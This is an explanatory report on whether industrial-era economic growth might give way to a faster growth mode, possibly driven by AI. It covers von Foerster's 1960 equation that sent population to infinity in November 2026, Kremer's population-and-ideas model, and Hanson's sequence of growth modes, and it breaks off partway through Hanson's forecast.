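# Will industrial-era economic growth give way to another growth mode? The forecasts and how they have fared

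## How fast the world economy has grown, and what would count as a new growth mode

Economic growth is the rise in the inflation-adjusted value of what people produce. Economists call the yearly total for the whole world gross world product, or GWP. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. For most of the time since farming began, a doubling took many centuries, and before farming it took far longer. Growth has been as fast as it is now only since about 1950.

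Forecasters disagree about how long industrial-era growth will last. Growth may continue at about its recent rate. It may speed up again, perhaps by as large a factor as when industry overtook farming. Most forecasters who expect this think it would be caused by machines that can replace human workers and researchers. Or growth may dwindle as populations stop growing and each advance in technology takes more effort than the last.

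### Growth rates and doubling times

Doubling times make it easier to compare very different growth rates. If output grows at a constant annual rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3% a year that is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. At 30% a year it is 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years. After a decade, the economy would be a third larger at 3% growth and almost fourteen times as large at 30%.

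The rates below up to 2019 are calculated from a GWP series in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). David Roodman assembled the series at the grant-making organisation then named Open Philanthropy. The last two rows use the International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures from October 2026, as reported in Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026).

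| Period | World output growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging era, 1 million–10,000 BCE | 0.00035% | about 200,000 years |
| Farming era, 10,000 BCE–1700 CE | 0.05% | about 1,500 years |
| Industrial era, 1820–2019 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9% | 37 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 21 years |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 23 years |

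Roodman's series has no output figure for 1900, so the row for 1900–1950 uses an estimate of roughly $2.1 trillion in 1990 dollars. This comes from working back from the 1913 figure at about 2.1% a year, the rate at which output grew between 1870 and 1913.

*World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the World Bank projects lower growth than the IMF for 2026, at 2.5%, the weakest pace outside a recession in nearly twenty years. At that rate output would double in 28 years. Much of the gap comes from how the two institutions weight countries. The IMF's headline figure weights them by what their incomes can buy locally, which gives more influence to fast-growing poorer countries, while the World Bank's uses market exchange rates. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate table based on exchange rates. Roodman's series adjusts for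 local purchasing power, so the IMF's headline figure is the better match for the rest of this report's table.

One year's growth is weak evidence about the long run. War in the Middle East has pushed up energy prices in 2026, and investment in artificial intelligence has offset part of the damage. The IMF describes the world economy as "not simply slowing or accelerating", as quoted in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). It expects growth of 3.4% in 2027. It sees spending on AI hardware as a boost to demand so far, and according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026), it leaves open whether faster productivity growth will follow.

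### Where the old figures come from

Nobody recorded the output of the ancient world, so researchers estimate it by multiplying estimated world population by an assumed income per person close to bare subsistence. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains that for 10,000 BCE, multiplying 4 million people by $400 a year gives a gross world product (GWP) of $1.6 billion. The $400, in 1990 dollars, is the subsistence level proposed by Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose estimates underlie most long-run series.

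Until about 1800, most people are thought to have lived barely above subsistence, with better farming mostly increasing the population rather than the standard of living. In Roodman's series, income per person rises from $400 in 10,000 BCE to only $712 in 1820, while population rises from 4 million to just over a billion. Gross world product doubled almost nine times over that span, and population growth accounts for eight of the doublings, so economic growth rates for the farming era mostly measure population growth.

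The population figures are also uncertain. Scholars estimate them from fragmentary records, such as the censuses of ancient China and Rome, and from how many people a given kind of farming could feed per square kilometre. Published world totals for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers for decades. The estimated uncertainty in HYDE, a population and land-use database for climate modelling, is 5% either way for 1900, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. For the foraging era, Roodman has only three population figures to cover nearly a million years before 10,000 BCE, all from a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey, so the first row of the table is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

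Early estimates of output are also sparse. The series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, runs from the year 1 to 2025 and draws on Maddison's work for the early dates. Its first estimates are for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This produces at least one doubtful result. Income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

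These uncertainties matter little for comparing eras. If the figure for 10,000 BCE is wrong by a factor of two, GWP doubled seven or nine times before 1700 instead of eight. The average doubling time then changes from about 1,500 years to either 1,300 or 1,700, still far longer than 30 years. The figures are much less useful for measuring growth within an era. Estimated GWP rises by about half between the years 1 and 1000, which is less than the margin of error on the estimate for year 1. Whether such data can support a trend at all is disputed, and that dispute bears directly on David Roodman's model of twelve thousand years of output.

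Estimates for the modern period have a different kind of error, because official statistics poorly capture improvements in the quality and variety of goods. A lamp or medicine today does things that no sum of money could buy in 1800. The economist J. Bradford DeLong allowed for this by adding an extra quadrupling of GWP between 1800 and 2000, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. Roodman left out the adjustment because goods also improved between 800 and 1800 and he had no way to quantify those gains.

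### Has growth been steady since 1900?

Total world output has not grown at a steady rate. Growth after 1950 was more than twice as fast as in the half-century before, and then slowed by about a third. The growth rate of total output is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and output per person, and the two can be separated in Roodman's figures from 1913 onwards. His series for France, which he uses as a stand-in for economies at the technological frontier, allows a comparison with one rich country.

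| Growth per year | 1913–1950 | 1950–1973 | 1973–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 1.8% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| World population | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| World output per person | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| French output per person | 1.1% | 4.0% | 1.3% |

Both components of world growth rose sharply after the Second World War and then eased. The French figures have varied even more than the world's, and have averaged only about 0.7% since 2000.

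The strongest evidence of steady growth comes from the United States, where output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, doubling about every 41 years. Roodman calls this record remarkably steady and treats faster growth elsewhere as mostly catching up. A country behind the frontier can grow quickly by adopting existing methods until it runs out of them, as Japan did. On this reading, much of the fast growth from 1950 to 1973 came from a one-off opportunity to catch up. Total US output has grown less steadily than output per person, because population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s.

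"Steady growth" can mean two different forecasts, because a forecaster who expects no change in the American trend is also forecasting slower growth in world output. Suppose output per person at the frontier keeps rising by 1.7% a year and the rest of the world gradually catches up. World population now grows by about 1% a year, and even the high variant of the United Nations' 2019 projections has that rate falling to 0.7% by 2100. GWP growth would then settle at about 2.5% or less, well below its rate since 1973.

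### What would count as a new growth mode

A growth mode is a long period in which output grows at a roughly constant rate, separated from other periods by a large change in that rate. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, gives the usual division into a foraging era before agriculture, a farming era that began about 10,000 years ago, and an industrial era that began about 200 years ago. By the figures above, growth was more than a hundred times as fast in the farming era as in the foraging era, and has been about fifty times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era. Robin Hanson's sequence of exponential growth modes is the best-known attempt to base a forecast on this pattern.

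The changes in growth during the twentieth century were small compared with jumps of that size. From 1950 to 1973 the world economy grew about two and a half times as fast as in the preceding half-century, but the boom ended after 23 years, when GWP had doubled once and was partway through a second doubling. It makes more sense to treat the boom as a fast period within the industrial mode than as a separate mode. By the same standard, a return to 5% world growth in the 2030s would be very welcome but would still fall within the range already seen in the industrial era.

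Forecasters who write about AI often set a much higher threshold. They usually define explosive growth as GWP growth of 30% a year or more, although some authors use the phrase for any growth whose rate keeps rising. Thirty per cent is about nine times the average since 1973, so it would be a smaller jump than either of the earlier two. But at that rate GWP would grow a hundredfold in less than eighteen years, whereas the last increase of about that size took from 1820 to 2019.

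Poorer countries can raise total world output for decades by catching up with richer ones, but this stops once they draw level. Roodman points out that only growth at the frontier, in the leading economies, can raise world output per person permanently. A lasting new growth mode would therefore have to show up in output per person in those economies, not just in high world totals driven by poorer countries.

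Growth modes are also only one way to describe the past. Cold Takes contrasts them with continuous acceleration, in which the farming and industrial revolutions are the steeper stretches of a single upward curve. The gradual arrival of industrial growth gives this view some support. In Roodman's series, GWP grew by about 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1700, 0.5% between 1700 and 1820, 0.8% between 1820 and 1870, and 2.1% between 1870 and 1913, with no single date marking a switch from one constant rate to another.

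### Exponential and superexponential growth

Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so that every doubling takes as long as the one before. In symbols, dY/dt = gY, where Y is output and g is the constant growth rate. A bank deposit at a fixed interest rate grows this way.

Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself rises, so that doublings come faster and faster. The simplest version makes the rate depend on the size of the economy:

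dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of s × Y^B. If B is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. If B = 1 and the economy needs 100 years for its next doubling, the doubling after that takes 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and the whole infinite series adds up to 200 years. Output in the equation therefore becomes infinite on a definite date, called a singularity, and this kind of growth is called hyperbolic. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before that date, but it does not show when. Superexponential growth need not produce a singularity. In a 1988 model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee, growth can speed up for ever without reaching infinity at any date.

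The world economy has not grown at a constant rate over the long run. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses DeLong's estimates, finds that growth rates span five orders of magnitude and have risen roughly in line with the size of the economy. It also finds that growth fell well behind this accelerating trend during the twentieth century, and that growth rates have declined over the last half-century. Forecasters therefore have to weigh thousands of years of poorly measured acceleration against a few decades of well-measured growth that did not accelerate.

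### The equations behind the forecasts

To get beyond curve-fitting, economists ask what output is made from. A production function is an equation that gives output from the quantities of inputs. A standard form, known as Cobb–Douglas, is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labour, and α is a number between zero and one, commonly about 0.3. A is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of capital and labour combined, which economists treat as a rough measure of technology. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling A as well quadruples it.

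Acceleration can come from that last step. If a society reinvests part of its output in capital, people and technology, each round of growth enlarges every input, and output rises more than in proportion. Roodman shows that when all the inputs grow out of output in this way, and none follows a fixed path, steady growth essentially never happens. Standard models produce a constant growth rate because their builders assume that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. This does not make steady growth unlikely in reality, and the American record is evidence for it, but the theory offers no simple explanation for that record.

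How far growth in one input can carry the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can take the place of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that firms use when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%. A small example shows how much turns on it. Let output depend equally on machines and workers:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

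The elasticity in this equation is 1/(1 − ρ), and Cobb–Douglas is the special case in which it equals one. As an example, suppose an economy starts with one unit of each input, and the number of machines then grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a hundredfold rise in machines |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times as large |
| 1 | 10 times as large |
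| 2 | 30 times as large |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of machines could at most double output, because the number of workers is fixed. Any elasticity below one creates such a ceiling, since every input is essential and the scarce one limits the total. At one or above there is no ceiling. The same measure applies to tasks within production, and much of the argument over whether machines could bring explosive growth is about whether the elasticity between the tasks they can do and the tasks they cannot is above or below one.

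The remaining equation concerns technology itself. An idea production function gives the pace of technical progress from the effort that goes into research and the technology that already exists:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology and R is research effort, for example the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research happens at the same time. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder.

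Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ × A^(φ−1). If φ equals one, a constant research effort produces constant growth. If φ is below one, the same effort produces slower growth as A rises, so research has to keep expanding to keep the growth rate constant. When research effort grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at λn / (1 − φ).

Plausible values of φ vary widely. The economist Charles Jones used 0.5 in a 2001 simulation of growth since 25,000 BCE. Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues from American data for 1930–2015 imply about −2.1. If λ equals one and research effort grows by 2% a year, technology grows by 4% a year with Jones's value and by 0.6% with the value from Bloom and colleagues.

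Both calculations take the growth of research effort as given. If research effort depends on the number of people, slower population growth eventually slows technical progress. If it depends instead on funding from output, better technology raises output, which funds more research. Roodman finds that growth can then accelerate under plausible assumptions, even as discoveries become harder to make.

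## The 1960 equation that had population reaching infinity in November 2026

The best-known early forecast of runaway growth was for population, which grew almost in step with output for most of history. On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They fitted an equation to two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity in late 2026.

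### Why a larger population might grow faster

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. In the simplest model, the growth rate falls in a straight line as numbers rise, and the population follows an S-shaped curve that levels off. Fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes grow roughly like this, because more of them have to share the same food.

Von Foerster and his co-authors thought people were different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot communicate mostly compete. People form coalitions, and the authors imagined these linking up until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition can do more to protect its members from hazards and to improve their living conditions, so births exceed deaths by a wider margin. The authors offered this as a hypothesis, and gave it a simple form in which the growth rate rises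 with a power of the population:

dN/dt = a × N^(1+1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a and k are constants to estimate from the data. The equation is the same as the one for superexponential growth in output, with 1/k in place of B. If k equals one, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

### From the equation to a date

Moving the terms in N to one side and integrating gives

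N^(−1/k) = (a/k) × (t₀ − t)

where t is the date and t₀ is a constant that depends on the starting population. The reason for the infinity is easiest to see when k equals one. The left-hand side is then 1/N, and it falls by the same amount every year. Anything that does this reaches zero on a definite date, here t₀, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Under exponential growth 1/N also shrinks, but by a fixed percentage each year, so it never gets to zero.

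Solving for N gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

with K = (k/a)^k. The doubling time follows directly. For N to double, (t₀ − t)^k must halve, which takes a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/k) of the time remaining. With k close to one, that is about half. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the equation had population doubling in 34 years, then in 17, then in 8.

Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the equation's three constants to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50, with a typical error of about 7%. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday.

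The quoted margin of five and a half years may be less meaningful than it looks. Fitting all three constants at once was hard with the tools of 1960, and Roodman suspects that the authors first chose the date somewhat informally, then fitted the other two constants by ordinary regression.

To show how stable the date was, the 1960 paper estimated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But someone extrapolating Neolithic trends in 200 BCE would have expected today's population by the year 1000, according to a calculation by the economist Javier Birchenall reported in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Growth instead slowed from about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE to only 0.04% a year between the years 1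 and 1000, according to the estimates used in the economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

### How the forecast fared

It is hard to tell how seriously von Foerster meant the paper. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes him as a trained stage magician who never dropped his deadpan manner, and who once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter before learning that the letter was a joke. The paper did propose cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family.

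Demographers and mathematicians wrote to *Science* calling the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). In 1962 Harold Dorn wrote in the same journal that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes Dorn along with a simpler objection, that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy.

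That objection is correct but weak, because the equation's doubling time doesn't fall below nine months until 2025. Thomas Malthus's estimate of population growth is a more useful comparison. Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* recounts that in 1798 he used American census data to argue that an unchecked population would double every 25 years. From 1977 onwards, the equation had the whole world's population doubling faster than that.

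The table below compares the equation with population estimates. The estimates up to 1980 come from Kremer's series, the 1987 figure from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the 2000 figure from Nautilus, and the 2024 figure from the United Nations.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
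| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 |

The fit to the distant past is worse than the authors' 7% suggests, because later scholars have put ancient populations higher than the 1960 estimates. The forecast did well for the first three decades after publication, though. Population was above the curve, by more than 10% in 1975 and about 7% in 1987. *Science* returned to the subject more than once. Stuart Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Birchenall found that the equation had consistently beaten conventional demographic projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s.

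Sources differ slightly on when population fell behind the equation. SciTechDaily puts it at around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. The equation gives 5.64 billion for 1994, and interpolating between the population estimates for 1990 and 2000 gives 5.63 billion, so population fell behind at about that time.

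Comparing population totals makes the equation look accurate for longer than it was. Its central prediction was that the growth rate would keep rising, but the rate had stopped rising decades earlier than the totals suggest.

| Population growth per year | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Estimated | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

The equation's population estimates were too low in the 1960s and too high from the 1980s, and for a while the errors offset each other. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". World population growth peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared.

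World population took about 127 years to double from one billion to two, then 47 years to reach four billion in 1974. The next doubling, to eight billion in 2022, took 48 years, but would have taken 23 under the equation.

The predicted date, 13 November 2026, passed without incident, with about 8.3 billion people alive, as UA.News reported in *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). If population had kept growing at its 1960s rate of 2% a year, there would have been about 11.6 billion. Growth since 1960 has therefore been slower than exponential, let alone hyperbolic. The forecast is too high even if the singularity is moved to 2032, the end of its margin of error. With the other constants unchanged, the equation still gives 22 billion people for 2024.

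Refitting the equation gives a later date but still overstates current growth. The web article *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the constants, and suggests that a singularity in about 2100 with k = 1.17 fits the newer data reasonably well. But that curve has population growing by 1.6% a year in 2026 and faster every year after, while the actual rate is about 1% and falling.

### More people, more ideas, more food

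Von Foerster and his co-authors did not explain in any detail how coalitions would raise the growth rate. Kremer supplied a two-part economic mechanism in 1993.

The first part is Malthusian. Land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less output than the one before, and income per person falls as the population rises. When income is above the level at which births equal deaths, the population grows until income falls back to that level. Better technology therefore leads to more people without making them richer. If β is land's share of output, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the population by 1/β per cent. Kremer considered one-third a generous estimate of β for a poor farming economy. At that value, the increase is about 3%.

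The second part is that ideas are nonrival, so one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a million use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is then g × N, where g measures inventiveness per person.

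Putting the two parts together gives a loop, in which more people produce more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people. The growth rate of population becomes

(dN/dt) / N = (g/β) × N

which is the 1960 equation with k equal to one. The best-fitting value in 1960 was 0.990, so the mechanism accounts for the shape of the curve as well as its direction.

Kremer tested this by regressing the growth rate of population on its size over 37 periods, starting a million years ago. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual growth, and the line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The 1960 equation, based on different data, implies 0.53 points per billion in 1960. Kremer found slopes between 0.50 and 0.82 using three other population series.

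In regressions that give each period equal weight, the relationship loses statistical significance when the Roman Empire begins to decline in the second century, regains it by 1000, and loses it again with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. It remains significant throughout if longer periods get more weight. Kremer preferred that method because short-lived disasters distort growth over fifty years far more than over five thousand.

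Discoveries may also become harder to make, as they do in the idea production function when φ is below one. Population growth is then proportional to N^(λ − β(1 − φ)), and growth accelerates only if the exponent is above zero. Suppose λ is one and land's share is a third. With Charles Jones's φ of 0.5, the exponent is 0.83, so growth still accelerates. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' American data imply a φ of −2.1, which makes the exponent almost exactly zero and growth roughly exponential. Kremer's own estimates of the exponent from population history range from about 0.9 to 1.4. Either discoveries were not becoming harder that quickly in the past, or something else offset the difficulty, such as a smaller share for land or larger populations making each inventor more productive.

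### Regions cut off by the sea

Population and technical progress have both risen for most of history, so the trend over time cannot by itself show that the first causes the second. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice caps melted, around 10,000 BCE, the rising sea flooded land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have had more advanced technology when Europeans renewed contact.

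| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

Levels of technology followed the same order as land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked some Australian tools, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off. If population made no difference, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

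This is better evidence for the mechanism than the long-run trend is, because the regions are close to separate experiments. But there are only five, and a large land mass has other advantages, such as a wider choice of plants and animals to domesticate. Population density also fits less closely than technology. The range for Tasmania extends above the figure for Australia, which Kremer attributes to Australia's deserts. When Kremer calibrated the model to the Old World, it gave the Americas a density of 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate. The regional comparison supports the claim that more people produce more technology, but it doesn't establish how much more.

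### How falling fertility broke the loop

The loop depends on population keeping up with technology. For most of history it did, because technology improved very slowly. But the loop speeds up technical progress, while biology and custom limit how fast population can grow. Kremer showed that technology must eventually improve too fast for population to keep up. Income per person then starts to rise, because population growth no longer absorbs all the gains.

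In poor societies, extra income keeps more children alive, and population grows faster. Above some level of income the effect reverses, and people have fewer children. Kremer cites several explanations, including that higher wages increase the income parents give up to spend time raising children, and that parents invest more in each child's education. Once average income passes that level, population growth slows even though technology continues to improve.

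In what demographers call the demographic transition, birth and death rates both fall from high to low, and population surges because deaths usually fall first. The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that the modern boom came from falling death rates among children, not from larger families. Better sanitation, nutrition and medicine could produce such a surge only once, because death rates can fall only so far. SciTechDaily reports that the world birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, roughly the cut that von Foerster and his co-authors had proposed. Population is still growing because deaths have fallen too. The United Nations expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, IBTimes UK reports. The Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference*, scheduled in Vienna for the forecast date, had that peak on its agenda.

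With data to 1990, one of Kremer's tests showed little evidence that the old relationship had changed around 1970. Kremer still thought this slowdown was different because it came from rising incomes, whereas wars and epidemics had caused the earlier ones. Later data have confirmed the change. If growth still rose by 0.52 percentage points per billion people, a world of eight billion would be growing by about 4% a year, four times the actual rate.

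Since the demographic transition, people still produce ideas and ideas still raise output, but extra output no longer leads to extra people. A central question for forecasters who expect growth to fade is whether a shrinking population would eventually produce ideas more slowly.

### Machines in place of added people

If the missing link is a way to turn output into more inventors, machines might provide it. A richer economy could build more computers, and if these could do the work of researchers, they would produce more ideas, which would make the economy richer still. This loop would have the same form as Kremer's, with machines in place of the additional people. It could also run faster, since machines can be built in less than the two decades it takes to raise an adult. On this reading, the slowdown since 1960 is an interruption that lasts until machines can take over from population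 growth. Roodman, who fitted an equation of the same kind to world output instead of population, treats its predicted infinity as a sign that output might still increase enormously, and considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause.

The older evidence partly supports this argument. If Kremer is right that more inventors produce more ideas, the same could hold for artificial inventors, provided they are comparable to human researchers. But population figures from before 1960 cannot test this new hypothesis, because they record what happened when human numbers grew with the food supply. They don't show how well machines can replace researchers, how much output it takes to build and run them, or whether some other input would become scarce as land once did. Kremer also designed his model for historical rather than current conditions, and left out exhaustible resources and any final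 limit to technology. A good fit to the farming era is a reason to take feedback between output and ideas seriously, but the case that machines will restart that feedback needs evidence about machines.

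## Robin Hanson's sequence of exponential growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, described history as a sequence of growth modes separated by a few large jumps in the growth rate, whereas von Foerster's equation describes one smooth acceleration. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until the end of 2000), Hanson fitted this pattern to world output and worked out what another jump of the usual size would mean. In the May 2000 version, he concluded that within a century the world economy might be doubling every few weeks. The figures below come from that version unless another date is given.

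### Fifty-four points over two million years

Hanson started from DeLong's (1998) series of world output. DeLong had population figures but no income figures for dates before 1820, so he estimated income from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual world population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. DeLong assumed that the same relation held earlier.

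The preferred version of the series also includes DeLong's extra quadrupling of output since 1800, to allow for new kinds of goods. This adjustment raises the estimated growth in world output between 1900 and 2000 from 19-fold to 37-fold.

Hanson used the preferred version, but replaced its figures from before 10,000 BCE with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people around two million BCE and about half a million around 750,000 BCE. That gave him 54 data points, about a third of them from 1800 or later and only three from 10,000 BCE or earlier.

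For comparison, Hanson added a much older trend. Fossils suggest that the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million years, which is about 16 doublings. He treated this as the growth mode before humans, though he accepted that it was not obviously growth in output.

### Two ways of combining growth modes

Suppose an economy has a large sector that grows slowly and a tiny one that grows fast. For a long time total output follows the large sector. Eventually the small one overtakes it, and growth in the whole economy rises to match. Hanson's additive model is the sum of four such sectors:

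Y(t) = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + c₃ × 2^(t/D₃) + c₄ × 2^(t/D₄)

Each D is a doubling time, and each c sets the size of a sector. Hanson chose the eight constants to minimize the squared differences between the logarithms of the model's output and those of the data.

| Additive model | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
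| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 270 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 | more than 6.3 |

Hanson had trouble interpreting the mode with the 58-year doubling time. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry took longer than a simple sum of exponentials allows, but leaving it out made the fit visibly worse.

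His alternative was to combine an old sector x and a new sector y with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The constant a works like ρ in the earlier example of machines and workers. When a equals one, the formula is a plain sum. When a is very large, output equals that of the larger sector, so growth switches suddenly from one rate to the other. The closer a is to zero, the longer the transition takes. This version needs only three modes to describe human history, and it also has eight constants.

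| CES model | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Times faster than the mode before | Doublings of output | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 | 8.9 | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 145 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The high value of the parameter a for farming implies a sharp transition from hunting to farming. Hanson thought this made sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other more, since better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often spread back to farms.

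It may seem strange that industry only begins to dominate in 2020. During a transition, the growth rate in this model is a weighted average of the old and new rates:

g = w × g_new + (1 − w) × g_old, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The two sectors become equal in 2020, when w reaches one half. Total output is then 2^(1/a) times what the old sector would have produced alone, or about 1,600 times when a is 0.094. Industry could therefore have added more than nine doublings by 2000 and still not be dominant in this sense.

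When Hanson announced a draft on a mailing list in March 2000, the computer scientist Hal Finney doubted that farming could still be the larger sector and that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years (Finney 2000). Hanson replied that growth halfway through a transition is half its final rate, so the 15-year doubling time of the previous half-century was consistent with the model. In the May version he added that "farming" and "industry" should not be taken literally, since much of the non-farming economy must belong to the old mode.

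Hanson suggested that the new mode might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. The number of American engineers had doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. These rates are roughly consistent with his suggestion, but he called them only weak evidence.

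### How well the models fit

Hanson gives the average error as 1.8% for the additive model and 1.7% for the CES model, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which goes to infinity in 2004. These errors are presumably measured on a logarithmic scale, because they cannot be percentages of output. In DeLong's series, output is almost the same in the year 400 as in the year 1, but an 860-year doubling time implies a rise of 38%, so no such curve could pass within 2% of both points. The errors are more useful for ranking the models than for judging how accurate each one is.

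Even the ranking by fit needs some care, because Hanson's models have eight adjustable constants, compared with three for a hyperbola. A more flexible curve will usually fit better whether or not it describes the process that produced the data. The largest remaining errors come from rises and falls lasting 500 to 1,500 years, which neither type of model is designed to explain.

### From past jumps to a forecast

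To make a forecast, Hanson assumed that the speedup in growth and the number of times output doubles in a mode before the next one arrives vary in the same way at every transition. He then used each past transition as a sample of what the next might be like.

Hanson estimates the next mode's doubling time by dividing industry's doubling time by the size of each earlier jump in growth rate. In the CES model, industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and dividing 329 weeks by 250 gives 1.3 weeks. The other two jumps give 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The additive model starts from 15 years and has four jumps of very different sizes, so its estimates range from less than three weeks (about 0.05 years) to four years.

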